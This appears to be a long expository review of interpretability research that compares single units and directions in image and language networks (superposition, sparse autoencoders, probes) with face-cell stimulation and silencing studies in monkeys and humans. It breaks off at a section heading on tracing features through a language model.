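Yosinski's face detector was in the fifth layer, and Dobs's separate systems were clearest in the later layers. Both examples involve faces, but the claim is that recognisable encodings in general appear in later layers. In 2017, David Bau, Bolei Zhou and colleagues tested this systematically for image networks with a method they called Network Dissection.

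They collected about 63,000 pictures in which people had labelled the colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes, mostly down to the individual pixel. For each channel in a network, they chose a threshold that it exceeded at only 0.5% of positions. They then compared the places where it exceeded the threshold with the places labelled as a given concept:

IoU = area in both / area in at least one

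IoU stands for "intersection over union". It is 1 when the channel's active area matches the labelled area exactly. Bau and colleagues counted a channel as a detector for the concept with the highest IoU, if that IoU was above 0.04.

In AlexNet, most detectors in the early layers were for colours and textures, while detectors for parts and objects became common in the last convolutional layers. This supports the second part of the claim, at least for concepts such as "dog" or "wheel". The toy face detector also suggests this order, because it needs contrasts before it can combine them.

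However, an IoU threshold of 0.04 is lenient. Suppose a channel is active over 100 pixels, heads cover 420 pixels, and 20 pixels are in both. The IoU is 20 / (100 + 420 − 20) = 0.04, which puts the channel at the threshold for a head detector even though 80% of its active area is outside heads. The threshold is low partly because the method limits each channel to a small share of the pixels. If a channel can be active over only 0.5% of the pixels and a concept covers 10%, the IoU is at most 0.05, even when all of the channel's active pixels fall within the concept.

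The method also can't find anything missing from its list of about 1,200 concepts. The list leaves out edges at particular angles, which are among the easiest things to recognise in a trained network. AlexNet's first layer has 96 sets of weights, each covering a patch of 11 × 11 pixels. When these are printed as small pictures, many are plainly stripes at one angle, and most of the others are blobs of colour. The striped ones are tuned to orientation, like cells in V1.

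First-layer units are easy to interpret because their inputs are pixels, so a picture of a unit's weights shows what it responds to. A second-layer unit has more than a thousand weights, which apply to the outputs of other units, so a picture of them is hard to interpret. The weights of units in the last layers are no easier to interpret, but many of these units respond to things with everyday names.

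Units therefore don't simply become easier to recognise with depth. The hardest to describe may be those in the middle layers, which no longer respond to simple edges and don't yet respond to whole objects. The brain seems similar, since models that explained V1 cells well were much less successful with cells in areas such as V4. A V4 cell might respond to a particular curve at the upper left of a shape, a preference that an experimenter can measure exactly but would struggle to name.

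## Should one look for meaning in single units or in directions of activity?

A unit without a name may still belong to a pattern that has one. The activity of a layer is a list of numbers, one for each unit, and a weighted sum of them measures how far the activity lies along a direction:

activity along v = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + … + vₙhₙ

Here h₁, h₂, … are the outputs of the units, and the weights v₁, v₂, … define the direction. A single unit is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the others are 0. A face cell's preferred axis is also a direction, but in a space of stimulus features, whereas the directions in this section combine the activity of many units.

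Researchers have had good reason to hope that meaning can be found in single units, because a layer of 512 units has infinitely many directions to examine but only 512 units.

### Any direction can look meaningful

The usual way to interpret a unit was to find the pictures that activated it most and look for something they had in common. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) also did this for random directions. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the top pictures for one unit shared a diagonal stroke, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. In AlexNet, the top photographs for units and for random directions also seemed to share features. They concluded that single units have no special status, and that the information lies in the space of activity as a whole.

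But they judged the pictures by eye and looked only at those that produced the highest activity. A direction can respond to two unrelated things even when its top pictures all show the same one. Suppose the activity along a direction is 0.8 × dog + 0.6 × car, where "dog" and "car" measure from 0 to 10 how clearly a picture shows each. If no picture shows both, the clearest dogs score 8 and the clearest cars score 6, so the ten highest-scoring pictures in a large collection will all show dogs, and an observer will call this a dog direction.

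Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, repeated the comparison with their IoU measure, which uses labelled areas in the whole collection of pictures. They replaced each of the 256 channels in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes with a random weighted sum of all 256. They chose the weights so that the change was a rotation, which loses no information. The number of concepts with a detector fell by 80%, though it should have stayed about the same if random directions were as meaningful as units.

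The rotated activity was about as useful to a network: when Zhou and colleagues retrained the later layers of an AlexNet on it, accuracy was 51.7%, compared with 51.9% without the rotation. Some of the rotated directions also looked convincing. The top pictures for the rotated direction that best matched heads seemed highly consistent, but over the whole collection that direction matched the labelled heads less well than the best single unit did. This probably explains why Szegedy and colleagues saw no difference between single units and other directions.

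So the units in that layer have a special status, though the task doesn't require it. One likely reason is that a network applies its threshold to each unit separately, which treats the units differently from other directions. How the network is trained also matters. Zhou and colleagues found many fewer detectors when they used batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activity during training, although accuracy was about the same.

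### The features of "Zoom In"

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made the strongest case for studying units one by one. They made the speculative claim that "features are the fundamental unit of neural networks", that features correspond to directions, and that people can study and understand them rigorously. Most of their evidence came from single units in InceptionV1, a network trained to classify photographs. After thousands of hours of study, they believed that a typical unit was understandable.

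Olah and colleagues' best example was a family of curve detectors in an early layer. Each unit responds to a curved edge with a radius of about 60 pixels at one orientation, and together the units cover every orientation. Besides examining the pictures that activated each unit most, the researchers checked that pictures with moderate activity contained less perfect curves, and that turning a curve reduced one unit's activity while raising the next unit's. The weights leading into each unit make it respond to short pieces of curve that lie along a longer one, and later units for circles and spirals use the output. When the researchers set all the weights by hand according to this description, the resulting units behaved much like the originals. They accept that some rare stimulus might still activate the units for another reason.

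Other units in the early layers are simple but have no everyday name. High-low frequency detectors, for example, respond to fine detail on one side and only coarse variation on the other, which often occurs at the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. Nobody had expected such units, and the researchers found them confusing before they understood what the units detected.

Some units did not fit the claim because they respond to several unrelated things. Such units are called polysemantic. Unit 55 in the layer called 4e, for example, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. When a computer altered images to activate it as strongly as possible, whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts appeared, so the unit isn't responding to some subtle property that cats and cars share.

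In one of Olah and colleagues' examples, a unit in a middle layer responds to cars, using wheels at the bottom of its receptive field and windows at the top. In the next layer, the network spreads this information over several units that respond mainly to dogs. This is evidence against explaining polysemantic units as a failure to separate things like cats and cars, because the network already had a unit for cars before mixing it with other things. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and suggested that it saves units. Later layers can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appear together.

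### A unit for Spider-Man

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes the artificial units that most resemble concept cells. They are in CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match pictures from the internet with their captions. One unit near the end of CLIP's visual part responds to photographs of Spider-Man in costume, drawings of him, real spiders, and pictures of the written word "spider". The Halle Berry cell responds to a similar range of images.

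Goh and colleagues tested one of these units, which responds to Donald Trump, much more widely than anyone can test a concept cell. Trump is the only person for whom they found a unit in every version of CLIP. They labelled by hand about 650 pictures that activated the unit to different degrees. More than 90% of the pictures that produced activity above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. Below that level, the unit also responded to people who had worked with him, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon. Pictures of Martin Luther King and rainbow flags pushed its activity below zero. Goh and colleagues compare such a unit to a landscape of associations in which the person is the tallest peak.

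They also classified a sample of 50 units from the same layer, and judged 76% to be interpretable, 18% polysemantic and 6% not yet understood. With only 50 units, the true share of interpretable ones could be between 64% and 88%, and a stricter judge might have given a lower figure. Training with captions probably made more units interpretable, because a network that has to match a picture of a spider with the word "spider" benefits from units that respond to both.

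Goh and colleagues write that the vast majority of people CLIP recognises don't have their own unit, and that combinations of units represent them instead. The Trump unit helps represent Pence. OpenAI also reports that CLIP could often recognise that a photograph came from San Francisco, and sometimes from which neighbourhood, but the researchers never found a San Francisco unit. They suspected that the information lay along a direction of activity or in some more complicated form.

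### What single units hide

Much information can be missing from single units in a face network. In *Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification*, Parde, Hill and colleagues (2020) studied a network trained on 5.7 million pictures of 58,020 people. They tested its 512 top-layer units with about 22,000 pictures of 3,531 people.

A few units chosen at random carried some information about who was in a picture. Parde and colleagues measured this with the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that two pictures of the same person give more similar activity than two pictures of different people. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was almost 1 with all 512 units, 0.95 with 16 units chosen at random, and 0.72 with two.

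The units mixed identity with other information. On average, differences between people explained 69% of the variation in a unit's activity, while gender explained 0.45% and the angle of the head 0.2%. The 69% is somewhat inflated, because with only about six pictures per person, even random activity would give about 16%. But identity clearly dominated, and a physiologist recording from one of these units would have concluded that it was tuned to identity and not to the angle of the head. Yet a weighted sum of all the units predicted the angle to within about 7 degrees on average, and another classified gender correctly for 91% of pictures.

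Parde and colleagues then applied principal component analysis to the whole layer's activity. Identity was strongest along the first 150 or so directions, gender mostly between about the 150th and the 200th, and the angle of the head beyond that. Each unit overlapped about equally with all three groups of directions. They concluded that meaning lies in directions, and that physiologists should stop expecting single cells in late visual areas to be tuned to nameable properties.

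Parde and colleagues argue that nothing in training should cause units to align with meaningful directions, but the units in Zhou's AlexNet were aligned with such directions to some extent. The identity-selective units in the face network that Wang and colleagues studied could also distinguish new faces. Whether single units are informative seems to depend on the network and the layer.

Mixed units also don't prove superposition. Suppose a layer has two units and represents only identity (i) and head angle (a):

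u₁ = 0.8i − 0.6a

u₂ = 0.6i + 0.8a

Both units respond to both properties, but 0.8u₁ + 0.6u₂ equals i, and 0.8u₂ − 0.6u₁ equals a. The two directions are at right angles, so neither property interferes with the other. Parde's 512 principal components are also at right angles. The network's information lay along directions that didn't line up with single units, but the analysis doesn't show that the network stored more features than it had units.

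### Three features in two units

A layer can store more features than units only if their directions overlap. The smallest example with two units has three features, which we can call cat, car and house, at angles of 120° to each other:

cat = (1, 0)

car = (−0.5, 0.87)

house = (−0.5, −0.87)

The first number is the feature's effect on the first unit, and the second number is its effect on the second unit. The value 0.87 is √3/2 rounded. The first unit responds to all three features, so it is polysemantic. The overlap between two directions is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. For cat and car it is 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5, and the other two pairs of features give the same result.

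To read a feature back, a later layer can take the activity along its direction and turn negative results into zero:

| Present in the picture | Activity of the two units | Along cat, car, house | After thresholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Cat and car | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Cat, and a faint car (0.5) | (0.75, 0.43) | 0.75, 0, −0.75 | 0.75, 0, 0 |
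| Cat, car and house | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is active, thresholding recovers it perfectly, because its interference with the other two is negative and is set to zero. When two features are active, each reduces the other. A cat and a car of equal strength both come out at half strength, and a faint car beside a strong cat disappears. When all three features are equally strong, they cancel, and the activity is the same as for an empty picture.

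The arrangement therefore works well only if features are rare. If each of three independent features is present in 5% of pictures, 95% of the pictures that contain any of them contain exactly one. If each is present in half of the pictures, the figure drops to 43%.

In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), small networks had to compress features into a smaller number of units and then reconstruct them. The networks switched abruptly, as in a phase change, between storing features in superposition and not doing so, and the stored features formed regular shapes such as triangles, pentagons and tetrahedrons. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) summarises the conditions for superposition as a ranking in which each number is far smaller than the next: active features, units, total features, and possible combinations of features.

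The number of features that fit depends on how the next layer reads them. A method slower than thresholding could recover both the cat and the car at full strength, because only one combination of two or fewer features produces (0.5, 0.87), but no method could recover all three. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that reading each feature with a single weighted sum requires a number of units that grows nearly with the square of the number of active features, while searching for the sparsest explanation requires a number that grows only slightly faster than the number of active features. But a real network may not have time for such a search before its next layer has to use the features.

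If a shortage of units causes the mixing, wider layers should have more units with a single meaning. Zhou and colleagues widened one AlexNet layer from 256 to 768 channels. Many more concepts then had a channel that detected them, while accuracy hardly changed. This fits superposition, although having more channels also gives more chances for one to pass the test for a detector. Increasing the number to 1,024 or 2,048 added few new concepts.

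Directions can also be hard to interpret. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) points out that increasing the activity along a direction can switch units in later layers on or off, so doubling the strength of a feature may produce quite different effects instead of doubling the original ones.

### Sparse autoencoders

In a toy model the researcher knows the features, but in a trained network somebody has to find them. The most popular tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a small second network trained on the activity of one layer of the first. It has two steps:

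z = [Wₑx + b]₊ (encoder)

x̂ = W_d z + c (decoder)

Here x is the activity of the layer, and z is a much longer list of numbers called latents, most of them zero. The weights are in Wₑ and W_d, and b and c are constants. Each latent has its own direction in W_d, and the decoder rebuilds the activity by adding up these directions in the amounts given by z. In the original version, training minimises

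|x − x̂|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activity, and the second makes active latents expensive.

The triangle shows why the second term is needed. Activity of (1, 0) could come from a cat at strength 1, or from a cat at 2, a car at 1 and a house at 1, because equal amounts of all three cancel out. Both explanations rebuild the activity perfectly, but the penalty is λ for the first and 4λ for the second, so training favours the first. The penalty also makes the latents too small. With λ = 0.2, the total for a lone cat is lowest at z = 0.9 rather than 1, because the reduction in the penalty is larger than the added error. Many newer versions therefore drop the penalty and keep only the k largest latents for each input.

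Sparse autoencoders became popular for language models, which predict the next word or piece of a word (a token) in a text. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) was one of the first papers to use them this way, and *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) extends the method to image networks. Sparse autoencoders typically have 64 latents per unit, so one for a layer of 512 units has 32,768 latents.

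Nobody can label that many latents by hand, so researchers usually collect the passages that activate a latent most and have a language model describe what they have in common. They then test the description on other passages. In one test, called fuzzing, they give the language model the description and passages with some tokens marked, and it predicts whether the marked tokens are the ones that activated the latent.

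### Labels from the best examples

A description of a unit based on the examples that activate it most may apply only to the collection those examples came from. In 2021, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues showed this for BERT, a language model from Google. They found the sentences that most activated a unit in each of several collections of text. The top sentences from one collection often had an obvious theme, but the same unit had a different, equally obvious theme in another collection. The same thing happened with directions, so using directions instead of units doesn't avoid the problem.

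Suppose a direction of activity has dogs as its top pictures in one collection, but in a collection without dogs its top ten are all cars. An observer would label it a dog direction from the first collection and a car direction from the second. Each label would pass a test on further top pictures from its own collection. The name "face cell" has the same weakness, since it describes only a cell's best stimuli in a particular set of pictures.

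It is better to sample a unit's whole range of activity than to look only at its strongest responses. Goh and colleagues did this for the Trump unit and found that it also responds, less strongly, to Pence.

### Testing the tests

A latent with an accurate description might still have nothing to do with what the network learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this by training sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. (A transformer is the type of network behind most language models.) They used models of several sizes, up to 6.9 billion weights, and scored 100 latents from each autoencoder by fuzzing.

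The scores for random and trained weights overlapped in the largest model, but the gap was wider in small models. Scores were close to chance only in a control that gave the network a new list of random numbers each time a word appeared. This suggests that the random networks did so well because a word normally enters as the same list every time, and even random weights turn the same list into similar activity. A latent can then respond only to "Tuesday" and be described very accurately. Similarly, untrained image networks have face units because the regularity is already in the input.

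Heap and colleagues did find a difference in *what* the latents responded to. They measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens, using entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the activity that falls on token i. A latent that responds only to "Tuesday" has H = 0, and one that responds equally to all seven days of the week has H = 2.8. In the trained models, the average rose from layer to layer. In the random ones it stayed low. Late latents in a trained model were therefore less tied to particular words, as one would expect if abstract features develop late. But the usual scores didn't detect this.

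Sparse autoencoders may still find real structure in trained networks despite this result. Heap and colleagues note that in an earlier study of networks trained on chess games, the autoencoders extracted far more meaningful structure from trained weights than from random ones. But a high score should be compared with the score for a random network. The autoencoder needs a similar control. Shi, Li and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which autoencoders whose latent directions could barely move from their random starting points scored almost as well on several tests as fully trained ones.

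### Is there one right set of features?

If a network has a definite set of features, different sparse autoencoders should find the same ones. In 2025, Patrick Leask and colleagues compared autoencoders of different sizes trained on the same activity. Some latents in a large autoencoder captured information that a smaller one had missed, so the small one was incomplete. Others were more specific versions of latents the small one already had. When the researchers trained another autoencoder on the latents' directions, it broke many of them down into simpler parts. It split a latent for Einstein, for instance, into parts for scientists, Germany and famous people.

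Neither description of Einstein is wrong. But a researcher who wants to count a network's features, or to check that none of them is dangerous, will get different lists of features from autoencoders of different sizes.

The sparsity penalty can also make a latent miss some examples of the feature it appears to represent. David Chanin and colleagues (2024) described latents that respond to words beginning with a certain letter but fail on a few of them. For the word "short", activating one latent for the word and another for "begins with S" incurs a larger sparsity penalty than activating a single latent whose direction includes both. Training therefore tends to switch off the general latent whenever a specific one can represent the same information. The label "begins with S" would fit nearly all the examples, but readers couldn't predict the exceptions from it.

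### Are they useful?

A practical test is whether latents help with a task researchers care about. If latents correspond to the concepts a network uses, a classifier built on a few of them should work better with poor data than one built on raw activity. Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) tested this by classifying text in 113 datasets, including some with few examples or wrong labels. The classifiers built on latents did better on some datasets, but had no consistent advantage over ordinary methods.

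In March 2025, an interpretability team at Google DeepMind reported a similar disappointment with sparse autoencoders. The team wanted to detect harmful intent in users' prompts to a language model. A weighted sum of a layer's activity, fitted to labelled examples, did this almost perfectly, even for kinds of prompt that were not among the examples. Classifiers based on sparse autoencoder latents did worse, especially on the new kinds of prompt. The team decided to give sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

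These results are evidence against sparse autoencoders but not against directions, because the weighted sum that outperformed the autoencoders is itself a direction in the layer's activity. The researchers found that direction using labels for the one concept they wanted, whereas a sparse autoencoder has to find every direction at once without labels.

Later in 2025, Kenny Peng and colleagues based a defence of sparse autoencoders on this point. They argued that sparse autoencoders are a poor choice when someone already knows the concept and has examples of it, but a good one for discovering concepts that nobody has thought of. The distinction is reasonable, but it makes the unsolved problems with labels more important, because unexpected concepts are the hardest to check.

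Others have tried to improve the method. A transcoder has a sparse middle layer like a sparse autoencoder's, but it predicts the output of a part of the network from that part's input rather than rebuilding the input, so it describes a step of computation and not only a state. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) concludes that transcoders are the better of the two for interpretability. "Matryoshka" autoencoders, named after the Russian dolls, nest smaller autoencoders inside larger ones. The first few latents must rebuild the activity without help from the rest, which discourages the autoencoder from breaking general features into specific ones.

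By September 2026, the survey by Shi, Li and colleagues could list useful applications in particular settings, such as monitoring a concept or steering a model's output. They also recommend separating claims by strength, from the weak claim that a property can be read from the activity to the much stronger claim that the network uses it. The stronger claim requires changing the feature and measuring what happens.

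### Words in the middle layers

A different approach is to look only for representations that a language model could put into words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) does this for Anthropic's model Claude. The title refers to global workspace theory in neuroscience, according to which most processing in the brain is unconscious and a small part becomes available to many processes at once, including speech and deliberate reasoning.

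The researchers, working at Anthropic, found a part of the activity with similar properties and called it the J-space. Their example is a pattern for "France". Once it is active in the J-space, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. Finding a separate France direction for each question would have been less interesting, because it would have suggested that the model had merely stored three facts.

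The J-space patterns are smaller than other activity in the model, so a search for the largest directions might overlook them. Most of what the model does doesn't involve them. When the researchers stopped Claude from using the J-space, it still wrote fluently and interacted normally but lost what Anthropic calls its higher-order cognitive functions. An observer who read only the J-space would therefore see what the model can report but miss most of the processing that produces ordinary text.

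*Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) places the J-space in "a band of intermediate layers". This fits poorly with the claim that recognisable encodings appear only late. The last layers of an image classifier are close to an answer such as "dog", so encodings of nameable things collect there. The last layers of a language model have to produce the next token, which might be "the", so broader ideas would plausibly be easier to find somewhat earlier. "Late" may then mean far from the raw input but not too close to the output.

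Anthropic developed both the model and the method, and independent replications would make the result much stronger. Dehaene and Naccache are outside commentators, but they work on the workspace theory, and their questions influenced the report during revision.

### Back to visual cortex

The idea behind sparse autoencoders came partly from research on vision. In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field looked for a set of patterns that could rebuild small patches of natural photographs using only a few at a time. The resulting patterns resembled short edges at particular angles, much like the stimuli that simple cells in V1 respond to most strongly. Heap and colleagues describe this as superposition under another name.

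Olshausen and Field analysed pictures, but a search for hidden features in the brain has to start from recordings. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) looks for interpretable directions in both kinds of system. By its measure of interpretability, directions from a sparse autoencoder scored higher than single units, and directions from K-means, a much simpler method, scored higher still. K-means sorts patterns of activity into groups, and the centre of each group is used as a direction.

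*Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) applies a sparse autoencoder to the internal activity of a transformer trained on recordings from neurons, rather than to the recordings themselves. The autoencoder keeps only the k largest latents. Any features it finds are features of the transformer's summary of the recordings. They may reflect how the cells work, but they may also reflect what was useful for the transformer's task.

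The main obstacle to using sparse autoencoders directly on face cells is the amount of data. Heap and colleagues trained most of theirs on 100 million tokens, and they had the exact activity of every unit in the layer. Chang and Tsao had noisy responses from 205 cells to 2,000 faces. A face patch contains far more than 205 cells, and two features that are easy to distinguish in the full population can look almost identical in a sample that small.

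## When does finding a recognisable encoding explain what a network does?

A recording can show that a unit responds to faces, but not whether the rest of the network uses that response. Suppose two units both have an activity of 1 when a picture contains a face and 0 when it doesn't, and a later unit computes

output = 1 × u₁ + 0 × u₂

An experimenter could read the presence of a face equally well from either unit. Removing u₂ changes nothing, though, because its weight is zero. Removing u₁ changes the output, which shows that the later unit depends on it. Even then, the experimenter doesn't know how the network computes u₁. A recognisable encoding therefore raises three separate questions:

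1. Does its activity correlate with the concept?
2. Does later processing use that activity?
3. Does naming the encoding explain the computation?

Recordings mostly answer the question about correlation, while stimulation and silencing can help to answer the one about use.

### Stimulating face cells

In *Microstimulation of inferotemporal cortex influences face categorization*, Afraz, Kiani and Esteky (2006) trained two monkeys to judge whether a noisy picture showed a face. The picture appeared for 54 milliseconds, and the monkey answered by looking at one of two targets. On some trials, the researchers passed a weak current into IT cortex in ten short pulses over 50 milliseconds.

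Researchers electrically stimulated 31 sites in monkeys' brains that had a face d′ above 1. At 19 of these (61%), the current made the monkeys answer "face" more often. It had this effect at only one of 55 other sites, and that site had a d′ of 0.94, just below the cutoff. The current never made the monkeys significantly more likely to answer "not a face".

Afraz and his co-authors described the choices with a logistic curve:

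P(face) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bx + λ))

Here x is the strength of the picture in per cent, positive for faces and negative for other things, and λ is the effect of the current. Suppose a = 0, b = 0.05 and λ = 0.5. The current then raises the probability of answering "face" from 50% to 62% for pure noise (x = 0), but only from 99.3% to 99.6% for a clear face (x = 100). It has the same effect as raising x by λ/b = 10 percentage points, which matters only if the picture is ambiguous.

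The monkeys are unlikely to have changed their answers because they felt the current, a general worry that *Playing the electric light orchestra* raises about stimulation experiments. The shift in their answers was larger at more face-selective sites, with a correlation of 0.64 when the current came 50 to 100 milliseconds after the picture. There was no significant correlation when it came in the first 50 milliseconds, before visual signals normally reach IT cortex. Larger shifts also lost the monkeys more of their juice reward, so they had no reason to change their answers as a strategy.

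The experiment is good evidence that later processing uses the activity of face cells. It is weaker evidence of what those cells encode, because the monkeys could give only two answers. Stimulating cells that encode an eye in an outline would also push an uncertain monkey towards answering "face". Even a weak current activates many neurons, so the result applies to clusters of cells rather than individual cells.

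In *The effect of face patch microstimulation on perception of faces and objects*, Moeller, Crapse and colleagues (2017) showed monkeys two pictures and had them report whether the pictures were the same or different, rather than whether they showed faces. When the researchers stimulated a face patch during the second of two identical faces, the monkey almost always answered "different", according to Caltech, where the team worked. The effect depended on placing the electrode at the centre of the patch.

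Stimulation had no effect on many other objects, but it affected some that were round or slightly face-like, such as apples and cartoon houses. Some of the affected objects did not activate the stimulated patch. Stimulation can still have an effect in these cases because cells that are silent for an apple have connections to later areas, and making them fire sends those areas a signal that an apple would never cause. The current can also spread through the connections between patches. Caltech researchers report that the rearmost patch, unlike the later ones, did respond to the affected objects.

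So stimulation can show that activity in a patch can change perception, but not that the patch normally contributes to perceiving apples. The effects on objects may also depend on a wider network than the patch itself. Over 14 sessions, the effect on faces was larger when the electrode was where fMRI showed stronger face selectivity, but the effects on apples, citrus fruit, pots and clocks were not significantly related to face selectivity. Fourteen sessions are too few to rule out a relationship.

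A monkey that saw a flash or felt a tingle could also reasonably answer "different". But a flash or tingle should have affected judgements of every kind of object, and judgements of many kinds were unaffected. Kumar, Mergan and Vogels (2022) found in *It is not just the category* that the effects of stimulating a patch that prefers bodies depended on more than the preferred category. It is therefore risky to infer what a patch encodes from the direction of a single behavioural effect.

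### Silencing face cells

Silencing a patch is a better test of whether the brain normally needs it. In 2017, Srivatsun Sadagopan, Wilbert Zarco and Winrich Freiwald trained monkeys to find faces in natural scenes, then injected muscimol, a drug that suppresses neurons, into ML. The monkeys became worse at detecting faces but not at detecting bodies or other objects. Injections outside ML did not affect face detection.

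This helps with a question recordings had left open, whether the brain uses face cells' weaker responses to things like clocks and chairs. The monkeys could detect objects without ML. Either later areas don't use information from ML to detect objects, or other parts of IT cortex supply enough of the same information to compensate. A single injection can't distinguish between these explanations. It also silences all the neurons in the area, so it doesn't show whether the monkeys need the cells' sensitivity to contrast, their preferred axes or something else.

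*Inactivation of face-selective neurons alters eye movements when free viewing faces* describes a more natural test. Two monkeys looked freely at each picture for 10 seconds, with and without muscimol in the middle face patch of one hemisphere. With muscimol, they still found the faces but neglected the eye on the side opposite the injection. This fits Issa and DiCarlo's recordings from PL, in which the first response depended mostly on the eye on that side. It also doesn't contradict Sadagopan's result, because a monkey with impaired face detection can still find a face in 10 seconds.

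### A patient who saw faces on a ball

Monkeys can't describe what they see when their brains are stimulated. For *Facephenes and rainbows* (2017), Schalk, Kapeller and colleagues had the rare chance to ask a human patient, who had electrodes along his fusiform gyri. They first found sites in the fusiform face area that responded strongly to faces, and nearby sites that responded more strongly to colour. Then they stimulated individual sites while he looked at various objects.

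When they stimulated the face area, he saw an illusory face whatever object he was looking at. In the transcript reproduced by Discover's *Facephenes*, he describes seeing "an eye, an eye and a mouth" sideways on a ball. On a box, the impression lasted only about a second. Stimulating the colour sites made him see rainbows. He reported no other change in the objects.

Schalk and colleagues conclude that some regions of cortex have a causal role in only one mental process. They also warn against assuming that the brain uses all the information scientists can decode from it. Their patient's reports support this warning, because changing activity in the face area did not seem to change how he saw a ball or a box, apart from the added face. But he might have missed a small change in the ball's shape while describing the face on it.

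This seems to conflict with Moeller's finding that stimulation affected monkeys' judgements of apples, but illusory faces could explain part of that effect. A monkey that saw a face appear on the second apple would have answered "different", even if the apple itself looked the same. Illusory faces can't explain the whole effect, because the patient saw them on everything he was shown, while stimulation didn't change the monkeys' judgements of many objects.

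Schalk and colleagues studied only one person. Discover notes that a patient in a similar 2012 study saw real faces become distorted but reported no illusory faces. The 2012 team had not systematically tested other objects, so the two patients may not have differed as much as it seems. *Fast temporal dynamics and causal relevance of face processing* covers more sites, with 52 in the fusiform area, 24 of them face-selective. Patients reported distorted faces only during real rather than sham stimulation, and only at some of the face-selective sites. These were informal bedside reports, but they suggest that a site can be selective for faces without noticeably affecting how a face looks.

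### Removing units from image networks

Researchers can remove a single unit from an artificial network and then test the network on thousands of pictures. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) did this in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* to find out whether selective units matter more than others. They measured selectivity by comparing a unit's average activity for the class that activates it most with its average for all other classes. Duyck and colleagues used a similar index for face cells.

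Researchers at DeepMind set each unit's activity to zero in turn and measured how much the network's performance fell. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, a unit's selectivity had almost no correlation with the drop (0.095). In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. DeepMind (2018) summarised the result as showing that "cat neurons" may be easier to interpret but are not more important.

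Morcos and colleagues also trained networks on pictures with shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. These networks depended more on individual units than networks that had learned real patterns did. A network that stores thousands of unrelated answers needs more of its capacity, so losing any one unit is more likely to cause mistakes.

These results depend on how damage is measured, so they don't necessarily make the search for recognisable units pointless. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) removed single units from an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. Removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Because youth hostels are one of 365 equally common classes, a 23-point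 drop there lowers overall accuracy by just 0.06 points.

The largest drop in accuracy among 365 classes would be above zero even if removing a unit changed the network's answers at random. However, the classes that lost the most accuracy usually matched the pictures that activated the unit. Removing a waterfall unit, for instance, lowered accuracy for waterfalls by 50 points. More selective units tended to have a larger effect on their worst-affected class. Selectivity was therefore a poor guide to a unit's overall importance but a fairly good guide to its importance for particular classes.

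Redundancy can hide a unit's role too. If two units both detect beds and the next unit takes their maximum, removing one has no effect, but removing both leaves the network unable to detect beds. Zhou and colleagues found that removing the ten units that mattered most to a class lowered accuracy on that class by more than 40 points on average, while removing random units made almost no difference. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) cites another study in which removing several units at once suggested that selectivity was mildly beneficial. The lesion experiments described earlier also removed face and object channels in groups.

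How researchers remove a unit also affects the result. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing a unit at its average activity did more damage than setting it to zero. Both methods put the network in an unnatural state, because its later layers were trained on the unit's normal activity.

### Training a network to do without selective units

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, avoided these problems by changing what the network learned in the first place. They trained networks to minimise

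classification error − α × average selectivity

If α is negative, selectivity adds to the total, so training discourages it. If α is positive, training encourages it.

Leavitt and Morcos reduced the average selectivity of a network trained on CIFAR-10 by a factor of 2.5 without lowering its accuracy. Reducing it by a factor of about 20, almost to zero, lowered accuracy by only about 2%. Reducing selectivity in another network, trained on more classes, raised its accuracy by more than 2%. Encouraging selectivity made all the networks worse. Leavitt and Morcos also checked whether selectivity had merely moved from single units to other directions of activity, and found that this didn't explain the result.

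Networks therefore don't need class-selective units to classify pictures, but an ordinary network may still use the ones it has. A network without them may learn another way to classify. Zhou's experiment is more relevant to the ordinary network because it tests units that the network has already learned to use.

Both experiments also concern selectivity for whole classes. A unit that detects wheels may be important for recognising cars, buses and bicycles, yet have low class selectivity because it responds to all three. Morcos and colleagues state that they did not test selectivity for such features.

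### Tracing features through a language model

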